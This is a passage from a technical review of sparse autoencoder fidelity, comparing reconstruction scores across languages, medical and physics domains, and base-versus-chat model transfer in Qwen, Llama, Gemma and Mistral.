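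On Russian, the repair raises explained variance for Qwen from 0.455 to 0.725, slightly above the original score on English. All the other languages except Japanese also end up above 0.719, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the seven languages narrows from 0.22 to 0.05. On general English text, the Russian features almost never fire, and explained variance, loss and L0 stay the same. But Koriagin and colleagues found that a residual SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, while beyond 200 million tokens the change was below 1%.

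### How much loss the Russian errors add

The study gives Qwen's loss on Russian with each version of the SAE spliced in, but not the clean loss, so loss added cannot be calculated exactly. A lower bound is still possible. The loss is 4.716 nats with the original SAE and 2.060 with the repaired one. If C is the clean loss, then

loss added by the original SAE = 4.716 − C ≥ 4.716 − 2.060 = 2.656 nats

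The inequality assumes that C is at most 2.060, i.e. that the repaired splice does not predict Russian better than the untouched model. An improvement would be surprising for a base model on ordinary web text. An increase of 2.66 nats means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls to 7% of its previous value, so the spliced model is no longer a useful model of how Qwen processes Russian.

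For Llama Scope, the same subtraction gives 2.538 − 2.411 = 0.127 nats, which corresponds to 88% of the previous probability. The bounds for chemistry are 0.17 nats with the Qwen SAE and 0.21 nats with Llama Scope. For the UN debates, they are 0.19 and 0.11 nats, respectively.

Qwen's explained variance on Russian is not dramatically lower than on chemistry, yet the bound on the added loss is about 16 times as high. Chemistry is more predictable, which accounts for some of the difference. The reconstruction may also lose the information that the next word should be Russian. The model would then spread its probability over English and other tokens, which would raise the loss a lot even if the rest of the activation is intact. Measuring how much probability the spliced model gives to Cyrillic tokens would test this. The study reports losses for Russian only, so we don't know whether the added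 loss is even higher for Japanese, which has lower explained variance.

### Fine-tuning and other repairs

Koriagin and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives. One adds 1,024 new features to the original SAE and trains only those, with the whole activation as the target. Another, stitching, fine-tunes every feature on the target text, picks the 1,024 that changed most and puts them into the original SAE. Full fine-tuning simply continues training the whole SAE on the target text. All the methods used one billion tokens. For Qwen and Russian, the results were:

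| Method | Russian: explained variance | Russian: L0 | General text: explained variance | General text: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.455 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| SAE Boost | 0.725 | 62 | 0.719 | 50 |
| New features in the same SAE | 0.741 | 71 | 0.708 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.505 | 60 | 0.702 | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.829 | 50 | 0.517 | 66 |

Full fine-tuning works far better on Russian than any other method and uses the fewest active features there, but it badly degrades the SAE on general text. Someone who only wants to study Russian could accept that. The same happens with chemistry, where explained variance reaches 0.837 on chemistry text but falls to 0.448 on general text, and with the UN debates, where the figures are 0.850 and 0.515. SAE Boost suits a researcher who needs one dictionary for several kinds of text, because its modules can be combined. With the chemistry,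 Russian and UN modules all active, explained variance is 0.714 on Russian and 0.713 on general text.

Training new features within the same SAE does slightly better than SAE Boost on Russian and chemistry, but it uses more active features and slightly reduces accuracy on general text. Training on the errors therefore has a modest advantage. Most of the improvement over the original SAE comes from adding features trained on Russian.

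### Why a thousand features are enough

Full fine-tuning on Russian gives good evidence that the training text caused the English-trained SAE's poor score on Russian in Qwen. After fine-tuning, an SAE of the original size reaches an explained variance of 0.829 on Russian, higher than the original SAE's score on English. By this measure, a sparse dictionary can capture Qwen's representation of Russian well. The gap also reverses with the training text. The English-trained SAE scores 0.455 on Russian, and after fine-tuning on Russian it scores 0.517 on general English text. Training two SAEs from scratch would be a cleaner test, since the fine-tuned one started from the English dictionary and had seen more text in total.

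A large part of the error also lies along relatively few directions. A thousand new features could not have recovered so much of the missing information if it had been spread thinly over tens of thousands of rare Russian features. The improvement doesn't come just from allowing more active features, either. Stitching uses three more per token than the original SAE and raises explained variance by only 0.05. On the UN debates, increasing the second SAE's average number of active features from 5 to 50 raised explained variance only from 0.774 to 0.798.

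Only part of the gain makes up for what the SAE's training lacked. The SAE had almost no gap on the UN debates, yet the added features still raised explained variance by 0.081, probably because any narrow collection of text benefits from a thousand features of its own. If Russian would have gained about as much for that reason, roughly 0.19 of its 0.270 improvement made up for a lack of Russian in training. A better control would add 1,024 features trained on general English to the original SAE and measure the gain on English. Koriagin and colleagues don't report this control.

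The missing directions need not correspond to a thousand Russian concepts either. *Multilingual Steering by Design* cites earlier work on XLM-R, another multilingual model, in which each language occupied a similar region of activation space, shifted by a roughly constant vector. If Qwen works the same way and the English-trained SAE cannot express the Russian shift, its error contains the same vector μ on every Russian token. The average squared error is then

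E‖e‖² = ‖μ‖² + E‖e − μ‖²

and one feature that fires on all Russian text could remove the first term. To check, a researcher could subtract the average Russian error from every reconstruction and recalculate both the explained variance and the loss. If both recovered most of the way, the SAE would mainly have lacked a signal for "this is Russian". If they hardly changed, it would have lacked features for the content. The two cases matter differently to someone who reads the features, because only the second means that concepts are missing from the dictionary.

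There is some direct evidence that the original features missed concepts in chemistry. Koriagin and colleagues found a new feature for oxygen in chemical contexts, but the original features closest to it in direction responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. The closest match to a new feature for hydrogen chemistry was one for personal relationships. Other new features had nearer equivalents. For example, one for energy values in chemistry resembled an existing feature for chemical reactions. The researchers also had a language model predict which texts would activate each feature, based on a description of it. The average score was 0.75 for the new features on chemistry and 0.67 for original features on general web text. These scores may not be directly comparable because chemistry is a narrower subject, but the new features are clearly not just noise.

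### Other measurements by language

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens of the Pile for the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They report that the SAEs also reconstruct other languages effectively, as measured by loss recovered on the multilingual web corpus mC4. The Pile is mostly English but includes the multilingual Europarl corpus, so some of these languages were not entirely new to the SAEs.

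Loss recovered stays high even when splicing in an SAE adds a few tenths of a nat, so "effectively" does not rule out a noticeable drop in quality. A failure as severe as Qwen's on Russian would still be visible in this metric. With a clean loss of 1.9 nats and a loss of 11.9 nats after deletion, the original SAE would recover only about 72%.

Brinkmann and colleagues also found a reason why English training can carry over to other languages. For each grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, they identified the 32 features that most influenced a classifier for it in each language. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. An SAE can learn such shared features from English or from a little text in other languages, but it would still lack language-specific features. *Sparse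 Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes such language-specific features in SAEs trained on multilingual text for Llama 3.2 1B.

Scores from small studies can mislead in the way that massive activations would predict. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes SAEs for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained separately on spatial reasoning tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic. On one task the explained variance looked nearly perfect in all three languages, at 0.9996 for English, 0.9989 for Arabic and 0.9965 for Chinese. The mean squared errors, in the same order, were 0.136, 0.252 and 0.798. The error on Chinese was almost six times that on English, even though the SAE for Chinese had trained on Chinese. These SAEs had nearly 115,000 features and at most 420,000 training tokens per language, so they are weak evidence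 of how a well-trained SAE would perform.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, measured three public suites on translation prompts. Their score is one minus the ratio of the error's length to the activation's length at the last token of the prompt. Depending on the layer, it was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma Scope 2, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen-Scope and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama Scope. Unlike explained variance, this score uses lengths rather than squared lengths, so a score of 0.55 means that the error has 45% of the activation's length, or about 20% of its squared length. They pool the languages and give no score for English alone, so the figures do not show how much the other languages affected the scores.

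Llama Scope did poorly here but well on Russian, which may be because the two studies measured it differently. Koriagin and colleagues averaged over ordinary text at one layer, while Qian and Scherrer measured many layers at a single position, the colon after the name of the target language. An SAE can do well on average but badly on a token with an unusual role. Qian and Scherrer judged the reconstruction too poor to run one of their feature experiments on Llama.

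The researchers could run the test in Gemma 3 4B, where good reconstruction did not guarantee that editing features would change the output language. They took prompts that called for translation into another language and replaced the activation at the final token with one from a prompt that asked for English. At the layers where this worked, 76–97% of the outputs switched to English. They then tried to produce the same switch by removing a few features for the old language and adding a few for English, but the share of English outputs stayed between 0 and 5%. The 50 most relevant features could express about 80% of the squared length of the switching direction at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15, around where replacing the activation began to work.

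This can happen despite a high overall score because the difference between two prompts can be small compared with the activation. An error of 5–10% of the activation's length can contain much of the signal that selects the language. Qian and Scherrer point out that a different dictionary, or a better way of choosing features, might still succeed.

### SAEs trained on many languages

Al Ghussin and colleagues ran something close to the controlled comparison needed to follow up the Qwen and Llama results. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Maltese and Tibetan. Both sets used the same architecture, training settings and number of tokens. They tested how well the features could steer the model into a chosen language and how good the resulting translations were, but they did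 not report reconstruction scores by language.

The multilingual SAEs did better on most measures, but often not by much. At layer 14 of Gemma, 54.4% of outputs were in the intended language with the multilingual SAE and 52.2% with the English one. The multilingual SAE also scored slightly higher on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality (73.6 against 73.2). At layer 15 of Llama, the multilingual SAE gave better translations (73.3 against 71.6), but the English one produced the intended language more often (60.9% against 57.0%). The English-trained SAEs evidently contain enough information about other languages to be used for steering.

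Llama Scope failed almost completely in the same test. Steering with it at layer 15 produced the intended language in 0.1% of cases, with a COMET score of 2.7. Al Ghussin and colleagues suggest English-skewed training data and the SAE's design as likely reasons. But their own English-only SAE worked, so English training cannot be the whole explanation. Such a low COMET score also suggests that steering broke the output altogether, which could happen if the fixed steering strength was wrong for the scale of Llama Scope's features.

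These results are consistent with Llama Scope's good reconstruction of Russian. During steering, Al Ghussin and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation, so the model still receives whatever the features failed to capture. The test measures whether the features separate languages in a usable way, and an SAE could reconstruct Russian accurately even if its features don't do this.

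### Languages with little training text

All seven languages in the SAE Boost study have plenty of text on the web. For languages with much less, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAE activations are about 20% weaker in medium- and low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and 26% weaker at layer 6. The paper attributes this to weaker encoding in the language model. An SAE with few suitable features for those languages would produce the same pattern even if the model encoded them well. Measuring reconstruction error for each language would help tell these explanations apart, because the error should rise as activations weaken if the SAE is the cause.

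Features can also respond less reliably in a language even when the average score changes little. In the study of Serbian, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described a meaning. He then checked whether they fired on the same sentence in Serbian. They failed to fire on the Serbian sentence up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and up to 1.35 times as often when it was in Cyrillic as when it was in Latin script. Selecting the features on English and Russian probably exaggerates the first ratio, as Karne notes, but does not affect the comparison between scripts. The labels, which a language model writes from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, did not reflect this difference in reliability.

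## Medical text: SAEs trained only on the target domain

Koriagin and colleagues started from SAEs trained on general text and adapted them to Russian and chemistry. O'Neill and colleagues instead trained SAEs from scratch on clinical exam questions, with no general text, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. The new SAEs explained more of the variance on medical text, even though they were trained on at most about 1% as much text. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from specializing in medicine, because almost all of the training text consists of exam questions in one format.

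### A gain of 15–20%

The dataset contains about 195,000 examples and 50 million tokens. About 183,000 of the examples come from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from medical entrance exams, and most of the rest come from American licensing exams. For each example, the researchers joined the question, the answer options, the correct answer and any explanation into a single string, averaging about 250 tokens.

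JumpReLU SAEs trained only on medical text explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's SAEs at every level of sparsity, and they also recovered more of the loss. They were trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features. Each SAE trained on 49 million tokens, roughly one pass through the data.

O'Neill and colleagues plot these results as curves, without a table of values, and don't say whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to Gemma Scope's score. Their summary on the website of Baseten, an AI company, is equally ambiguous. The improvement would be large in either case. As a rough baseline, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page about one Gemma Scope SAE at an earlier layer of the 2B model, gives an explained variance of 0.75. A gain of 15–20 percentage points would raise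 that to 0.90–0.95 and reduce the unexplained variance by 60–80%. A relative gain of 15–20% would raise it to 0.86–0.90 and reduce the unexplained variance by 45–60%.

The medical SAEs also had features that looked more medical, such as ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the enzyme test that distinguishes some bacteria. The Gemma Scope features listed for comparison respond to the word "often", to articles and to forms of the verb "use". These are selected examples, and they illustrate a difference in subject more than in clarity, because a language model's descriptions accurately predicted when the features in both lists would fire. Newer general SAEs may do better, since Google DeepMind (2025) says the training technique used for Gemma Scope 2 helps SAEs detect more useful concepts.

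### Predicting the error from the activation

An SAE's error may contain features that a better dictionary could have learned. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a test for this. Let e = x − x̂ be the error on an activation x. The test finds the matrix B and constant vector c that minimise

E‖Bx + c − e‖²

and reports R², the share of the error's variance that the linear map predicts.

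A good linear fit from x to the SAE's error suggests missing features. Suppose that x = s + m, where the SAE reconstructs s perfectly and misses m entirely, so the error is m. If the features in m use directions that s does not, a projection onto those directions recovers m from x, and R² is 1. Encoder errors, such as activating the wrong feature, depend on x nonlinearly, so a linear map predicts them badly. In practice there are more features than dimensions, so the missed directions overlap with the others and the map recovers only part of m.

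R² can also be high when no feature is missing. If an SAE has the right features but makes every activation 10% too small, the error is e = 0.1x, which a linear fit on x predicts perfectly. Engels and colleagues checked that such shrinkage did not explain their results. O'Neill and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in either the medical SAEs or Gemma Scope.

Engels and colleagues fitted the map on 150,000 activations from the Pile and scored it on another 97,000. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs, and was lower for SAEs with wider dictionaries or more features active. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

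When O'Neill and colleagues applied the test to Gemma 2 9B, the errors of the medical SAEs were less linearly predictable than those of Gemma Scope. This supports their claim that the medical SAEs had learned structure that the general ones missed. They also claim that the remaining nonlinear error is smaller, but this conflicts with another of their results. Their measure of it is

nonlinear unexplained fraction = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx + c)

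which is the share of the activation's variance that remains after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction. They report that this fraction is higher for the medical SAEs. On the same activations, a higher value means that more nonlinear error remains.

The results may be consistent if the reported nonlinear fraction is a share of the remaining error. For example, if Gemma Scope left 25% of the variance unexplained and the linear map predicted 60% of that error, the nonlinear part would be 10% of the total variance. If a medical SAE left 10% unexplained and the map's R² was 0.3, the nonlinear part would be 7%. That is a larger share of the error (70% instead of 40%) but a smaller share of the total variance. If the nonlinear part instead rose as a share of the total variance, then training on medical text removed linear error and added some nonlinear error, perhaps because 49 million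 tokens were too few to train the encoder well.

The test also can't show what the missing features represent, because a direction that marks a token as part of a list of answer options is just as linear as one for mononucleosis.

### Medical content or exam format?

O'Neill and colleagues kept the format uniform so that the SAEs would not need many features for the structure of the text. But only the medical SAEs could adapt to that structure during training, while Gemma Scope had to reconstruct it with features learned from other text. O'Neill and colleagues also don't describe setting any questions aside for testing. To evaluate the feature descriptions, they processed 49 million tokens from the same dataset, as many as they had used for training. A single pass leaves little chance to memorise individual questions, but having learned the format still helps on a test from the same distribution.

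They also don't report whether Gemma Scope does worse on medical text than on ordinary text. A large gain from specialising doesn't imply that it does, since Koriagin and colleagues' general SAE already did well on the UN debates and fine-tuning still helped.

Researchers could separate content from format by testing both kinds of SAE on clinical notes written in prose and on history questions laid out like MedMCQA. An advantage on the notes would have to come from medical content or clinical language, and one on the history questions from the format.

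SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools* provides results from a partly similar test. It contains two transcoders for MedGemma 4B, a medical model that Google built from Gemma 3. SAIL Lab, a group at the University of New Haven, trained them only on radiology reports, with eleven passes through the data. It then measured explained variance on 64 documents of each kind:

| Text | Layer 17 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|
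| Radiology reports | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Clinical questions | 0.965 | 0.963 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.884 | 0.961 |

At layer 29, the drop from reports to clinical questions is almost as large as the drop to Wikipedia, so being about medicine gives the questions hardly any advantage. The subject seems to matter much more at layer 17, where the transcoder leaves 3.5% of the variance unexplained on clinical questions and 11.6% on Wikipedia. The transcoders used about twice as many features per token (L0) on the questions as on the reports, so a comparison at equal L0 would probably make the questions look harder to reconstruct.

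SAIL Lab concludes that the computation at layer 17 is more specifically medical. But it gives no scores for transcoders trained on general text, which might also reconstruct Wikipedia less well at layer 17. The figures therefore measure how well these transcoders work outside radiology, but not how much accuracy they lose because of their narrow training. O'Neill and colleagues give no results on general text. The clearest measurement of that loss is still the sharp drop on general text after Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their SAE on chemistry.

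### Finding specialist text within a general corpus

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, specialised a general SAE for physics by fine-tuning it on web text rather than on a dataset in the target format. The SAE was for layer 12 of the first Gemma 2B model and had originally trained on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. They used about 9,000 tokens from physics papers as a search query to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in that corpus for the fine-tuning.

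They tested the result on other physics papers and on physics questions written as instructions, to detect overfitting to a template. At the same L0, the model predicted both kinds of text better with the specialised SAE than with one fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText. This depended on the search method. Searching by meaning worked on both tests, while keyword search worked reasonably well on the papers but badly on the instructions. Training repeatedly on the original 9,000 tokens improved the score on papers but worsened it on instructions. These results give some support to the concern about format in the medical study.

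In a second experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used general and specialised SAEs to remove gender bias from a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The classifier had to distinguish the biographies of professors from those of nurses, but its training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. On a balanced test, its accuracy for the worst group, such as male nurses, was 24.4%. Removing the SAE features that contributed most to the bias raised this to 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. The paper reports this difference of 12.5 percentage points as a 12.5% increase.

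The specialised SAEs needed only five biographies as a query and 8 million tokens of retrieved text. However, the advantage almost disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the features, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%. They also chose the features using labels from balanced data, which a user with only the biased examples would not have.

Even specialised training favours the most common features within its subject. To counter this, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss over N tokens with a tilted loss:

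(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on token i. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. When t is large, the tokens with the highest loss dominate. The tilted loss produced features for more of the rare tokens in physics papers, and a language model could predict from a description more accurately when these features would fire. Without it, the specialised SAEs gave better predictions of the text, but their features were no easier to describe than those of the baseline.

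The *LessWrong* post *Domain-specific SAEs* gives a possible reason. It fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on textbooks in subjects such as biology and mathematics, and also trained small SAEs on the textbooks alone. Both approaches reduced the added loss by similar amounts, even though the small SAEs had only an eighth as many features. But fine-tuning hardly changed the encoder, so the features still fired on the same examples and would have been interpreted the same way. A better fidelity score on a subject can therefore come from small adjustments to existing features, without new features for that subject. Training a second SAE on the general SAE's errors recovered slightly less loss but gave features that blind raters judged more specific to the subject.

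### Training on text that the model generates

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on text generated by the language model itself, rather than on text about a particular subject. They gave each model only the token that starts a sequence, let it generate about 100 million tokens or more, and compared the resulting SAEs with SAEs trained on FineWeb or the Pile. They reasoned that text from elsewhere may include material the model never learned to represent, and that an SAE trained on it may learn features of the dataset rather than of the model.

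The stability results are mixed. Cho and colleagues trained each SAE twice from different random starting points, matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, and measured stability as the share of pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, this share was 29% when the SAEs were trained on text generated by the model and 13–22% when they were trained on each of three instruction datasets. But SAEs trained on the Pile were more stable than those trained on generated text for all five models compared, and those trained on FineWeb were more stable for four of the five.

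The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the reconstructed activations to test how much useful information they preserved. The SAEs trained on generated text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 cases, often by less than one percentage point. These SAEs also had fewer features that fired more than 10% of the time on random tokens in five of seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 0.42% with generated text, 0.53% with the Pile and 0.55% with FineWeb, a difference of about 20 features in a dictionary of 16,384.

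The comparison with instruction datasets is relevant to the medical SAEs, which also trained on a narrow set of questions and answers. O'Neill and colleagues criticize general SAEs because their features change between training runs, but they don't report whether a second medical SAE would learn the same features as the first. A model that writes without a prompt will seldom write about mononucleosis, so an SAE trained on that generated text would still be unlikely to learn a feature for it.

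## Base-model SAEs inside chat models

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers often study a chat model with an SAE trained on its base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, applies an SAE from the base version of GPT-4o to conversations with versions that had further training. The SAE is useful only if the further training left the activations fairly similar. In most chat models tested, an SAE from the base model adds little more loss than one trained on the chat model itself. The gap in explained variance is larger, and both kinds of SAE explain less variance on the chat model's replies than on ordinary text.

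### Three pairs of models on plain text

In 2024, researchers compared base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first Gemma 2B. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, using residual stream activations from a middle layer on Pile text with no chat formatting. They then spliced each SAE into the chat model and scored it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile. Because both SAEs were trained on this kind of text, a large gap between their scores should come from the difference in weights between the base and chat models.

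The scores below leave out outlier-norm activations, which are many times longer than usual and make up less than 1% of the total.

| Chat model | SAE from | L0 | Loss added (nats) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
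| Gemma 2B | Chat model | 60 | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Base model | 219 | 6.99 | −1,499% |

Transfer fails completely in Gemma. In Mistral's chat model, the base SAE adds slightly less loss than the 0.12 nats it adds in the base model, and only 0.02 nats more than the chat SAE. But it leaves 27% more variance unexplained than the chat SAE, even though it uses 25% more features per token. In Qwen, the base SAE leaves 71% more variance unexplained than the chat SAE but adds much less loss.

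### Why loss and explained variance disagree

Let δ = x̂ − x be the change that splicing makes to an activation. For small changes,

loss added ≈ E[gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ]

where g is the gradient of the loss (how fast the loss rises as the activation moves in each direction) and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Explained variance depends on ‖δ‖² instead, which counts every direction equally.

H is close to zero in directions that later layers hardly use, so errors in those directions have almost no effect on the model's output. The base SAE's additional errors in Mistral may lie mostly in such directions.

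The term with g can be negative, so a splice can also improve the predictions. This could happen if chat training made a model worse at predicting web text and the base SAE failed to reproduce that change, since the spliced model would then behave a little more like the base model. Both chat models are worse at predicting the Pile than their base models, with clean loss rising from 1.51 to 1.70 nats in Mistral and from 2.29 to 2.99 in Qwen. The increase is larger in Qwen, the model in which the base SAE adds less loss than the chat SAE.

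That fits the explanation but does not prove it. A direct test would compare the spliced model's predictions with those of both unmodified models. If the spliced model's predictions had moved from the chat model's towards the base model's, the low added loss would partly reflect the SAE undoing some of the chat training. This would be a serious error for anyone studying what chat training changed, even though it would improve the loss score.

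### When transfer fails altogether

An explained variance of −1,499% means that the squared error is about 16 times the variance of the activations. On the Pile, the chat version of Gemma has a loss of 10.12 nats with the base SAE spliced in, compared with 12.45 when zeros replace the activations. On the chat model's own replies, splicing in the SAE gives a higher loss than zeroing the activations, at 19.45 nats against 12.73.

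The chat SAE explains 79.1% of the variance in Gemma's chat activations, so these activations are not inherently hard to reconstruct. The base SAE probably fails on them because the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ much more than is usual for a model and its fine-tuned version. Base SAEs transfer well to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, so the failure does not extend to the whole Gemma family.

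A second experiment supports the explanation with activations. It used an SAE for base Mistral-7B and one for base Gemma 2B, and applied them to publicly available fine-tuned models. The Mistral model had extra training on mathematics. The Gemma model had extra training on Python, but its developers had started from the chat version, so its weights had changed twice. The researchers ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same 256,000 tokens of general text and measured the cosine similarity between their activations. It averaged 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. For two vectors x and x′ of equal length at an angle θ,

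‖x′ − x‖² / ‖x‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

so these averages correspond to changes of about 7% and 66% of the squared length.

The SAEs performed accordingly. In Mistral, the SAE added 0.15 nats of loss in the base model and 0.16 in the mathematics model, while explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58. In Gemma, the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21 nats and explained variance fell to −10.27. Four models are too few to set a threshold, but comparing activations is a sensible first check because it takes one pass through each model and needs no SAE.

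In the same experiment, the researchers took about 1,000 features per model and correlated each one's activations in the base model with those in the fine-tuned model on the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.39 in Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma features still had a correlation above 0.8, so some features may keep their meaning even when the reconstruction as a whole is useless. However, 48% of the Gemma dictionary never fired in the base model. Nearly all of those features fired at least once in the Python model, although those the researchers sampled did so only weakly. Labels based on base-model activations can't explain these features.

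Neither fine-tuned model was tested on the subject it was fine-tuned on. The Mistral result shows that an SAE can still work on general text after the model is fine-tuned on mathematics, but not that it works on mathematics.

### Outlier activations and a cheap repair

The scores for the three pairs exclude outlier activations because a base SAE reconstructs the chat model's outliers very badly. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, these outliers are 0.2% of activations, but including them raises the base SAE's mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350. The chat SAE's error does not change, so the problem is specific to transferring the base SAE to the chat model.

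A likely reason is that each SAE learns the size and direction of its own model's outliers quite precisely, so a small relative change in an outlier produces a large absolute error. If an outlier is 50 times as long as a typical activation and the SAE gets its length wrong by 10%, the error is five times as long as a typical activation. Attention can then carry the error to later tokens.

Chat training also changes where outliers occur. In base Qwen, they appear only on the first token of the sequence. In the chat version, they are more than three times as common, and the additional ones are all in the first ten positions. In Mistral, newlines account for about a quarter of the outliers before chat training and nearly half afterwards. Chat replies often contain lists and short paragraphs, so a score that filters outliers could leave out some of the newlines that separate one point from the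 next.

Further training on a small amount of text fixes most of this. The researchers continued training the base SAE for Mistral on five million activations from the chat model, less than 1% of the 800 million tokens used to train the original SAE. For Qwen they used 2.5 million. The scores below are on the Pile and include the outliers.

| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Loss added (nats) | Explained variance |
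|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | 28 | 0.43 | 76.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base, fine-tuned | 28 | 0.39 | 74.2% |

In Mistral, fine-tuning repaired the outliers and also improved the base SAE in other ways. Without the outliers, the base SAE had explained 60.9% of the variance, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between that and the chat SAE. The fine-tuned SAE also used fewer active features than either. The researchers did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret as those of an SAE trained from scratch. They also didn't try the repair on Gemma, which would have been the hardest test.

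### Replies and user messages

Chat models are normally used on conversations, not web pages, so the researchers tested the SAEs on about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training chat models. Each chat model answered the instructions, always picking the most likely next token, and the researchers scored the SAEs separately on the instructions and the replies.

The results help separate the effect of new weights from that of new text. This table gives the share of variance left unexplained, excluding outliers.

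| SAE | Tested on | Mistral-7B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base model, Pile | 31.9% | 25.6% |
| Base | Chat model, Pile | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| Base | Chat model, its own replies | 50.3% | 43.0% |
| Chat | Chat model, Pile | 30.8% | 23.9% |
| Chat | Chat model, its own replies | 45.6% | 33.4% |

Mistral's base SAE loses 7 percentage points when it is moved from the base model to the chat model, and another 11 when the text changes from the Pile to the chat model's replies. The chat SAE was trained on the chat model's activations, but it still loses 15 points on the replies because it too learned only from the Pile. Training an SAE on a chat model's activations is therefore not enough to prepare it for that model's replies.

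In Qwen, most of the base SAE's loss of accuracy comes from the weights. The squared error is 12% lower on the replies than on the Pile, and the unexplained share of variance rises only because the activations vary less. The two models therefore differ in whether weights or text matter more, and 50 short conversations are too few to settle the question.

On Mistral's replies, the base SAE adds 0.33 nats of loss and the chat SAE adds 0.30, more than three times as much as on the Pile. Without an SAE, the loss is only 0.16 nats because the replies consist of the tokens the model itself ranked most likely. Splicing in the base SAE lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 85% to 61%. Generating the replies by always picking the most likely token probably exaggerates the effect, since an error can easily lower that token's probability but has little room to raise it.

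Loss is a poor measure of SAE quality on users' messages because chat models predict those messages badly. Qwen's clean loss on them is 4.20 nats. The base SAE lowers this by 0.51 nats, while the chat SAE raises it by 2.35, so the base SAE looks better by loss. Yet the chat SAE reconstructs the same activations more accurately, explaining 67.1% of the variance, compared with 55.3% for the base SAE.

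A user's message matters because of its effect on the reply. The researchers spliced in the SAEs only at the positions they were scoring, so when they scored the reply, the model had processed the instruction with its original activations. A more useful test would splice in the SAE over the instruction alone and measure how much the model's predictions for the reply change. If the SAE dropped a detail such as "in two sentences", those predictions would change, even though the loss on the instruction might not.

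### Larger samples from Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the model's 42. The prompts came from Google's training data for an earlier chat model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The base SAEs added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model. They were still reasonably accurate by explained variance, but trailed the chat SAEs by more on that measure.

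This loss result is more reliable than the one for Mistral, and not just because of the sample size. The researchers sampled each reply at a temperature of 1, which means that tokens appeared with exactly the probabilities that the model gave them. In the notation used earlier for the Pile subsets, the true distribution r is then the model's own distribution p, and

loss added = KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖p) = KL(p‖q)

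Any change to the chat model's predictions raises the expected loss here, so splicing in the base SAE can't lower it by making the chat model more like the base model. The low added loss therefore shows that the base SAE preserved the chat model's predictions on average.

The comparison covers only the weights, however, since neither kind of SAE had learned from real replies. An SAE that had might beat both.

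A simple change of scale does not cause the gap in explained variance. When the researchers rescaled the chat model's activations to match the average size of the base model's, individual SAEs used fewer features, but the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy became very slightly worse.

### New features or old ones at new strengths?

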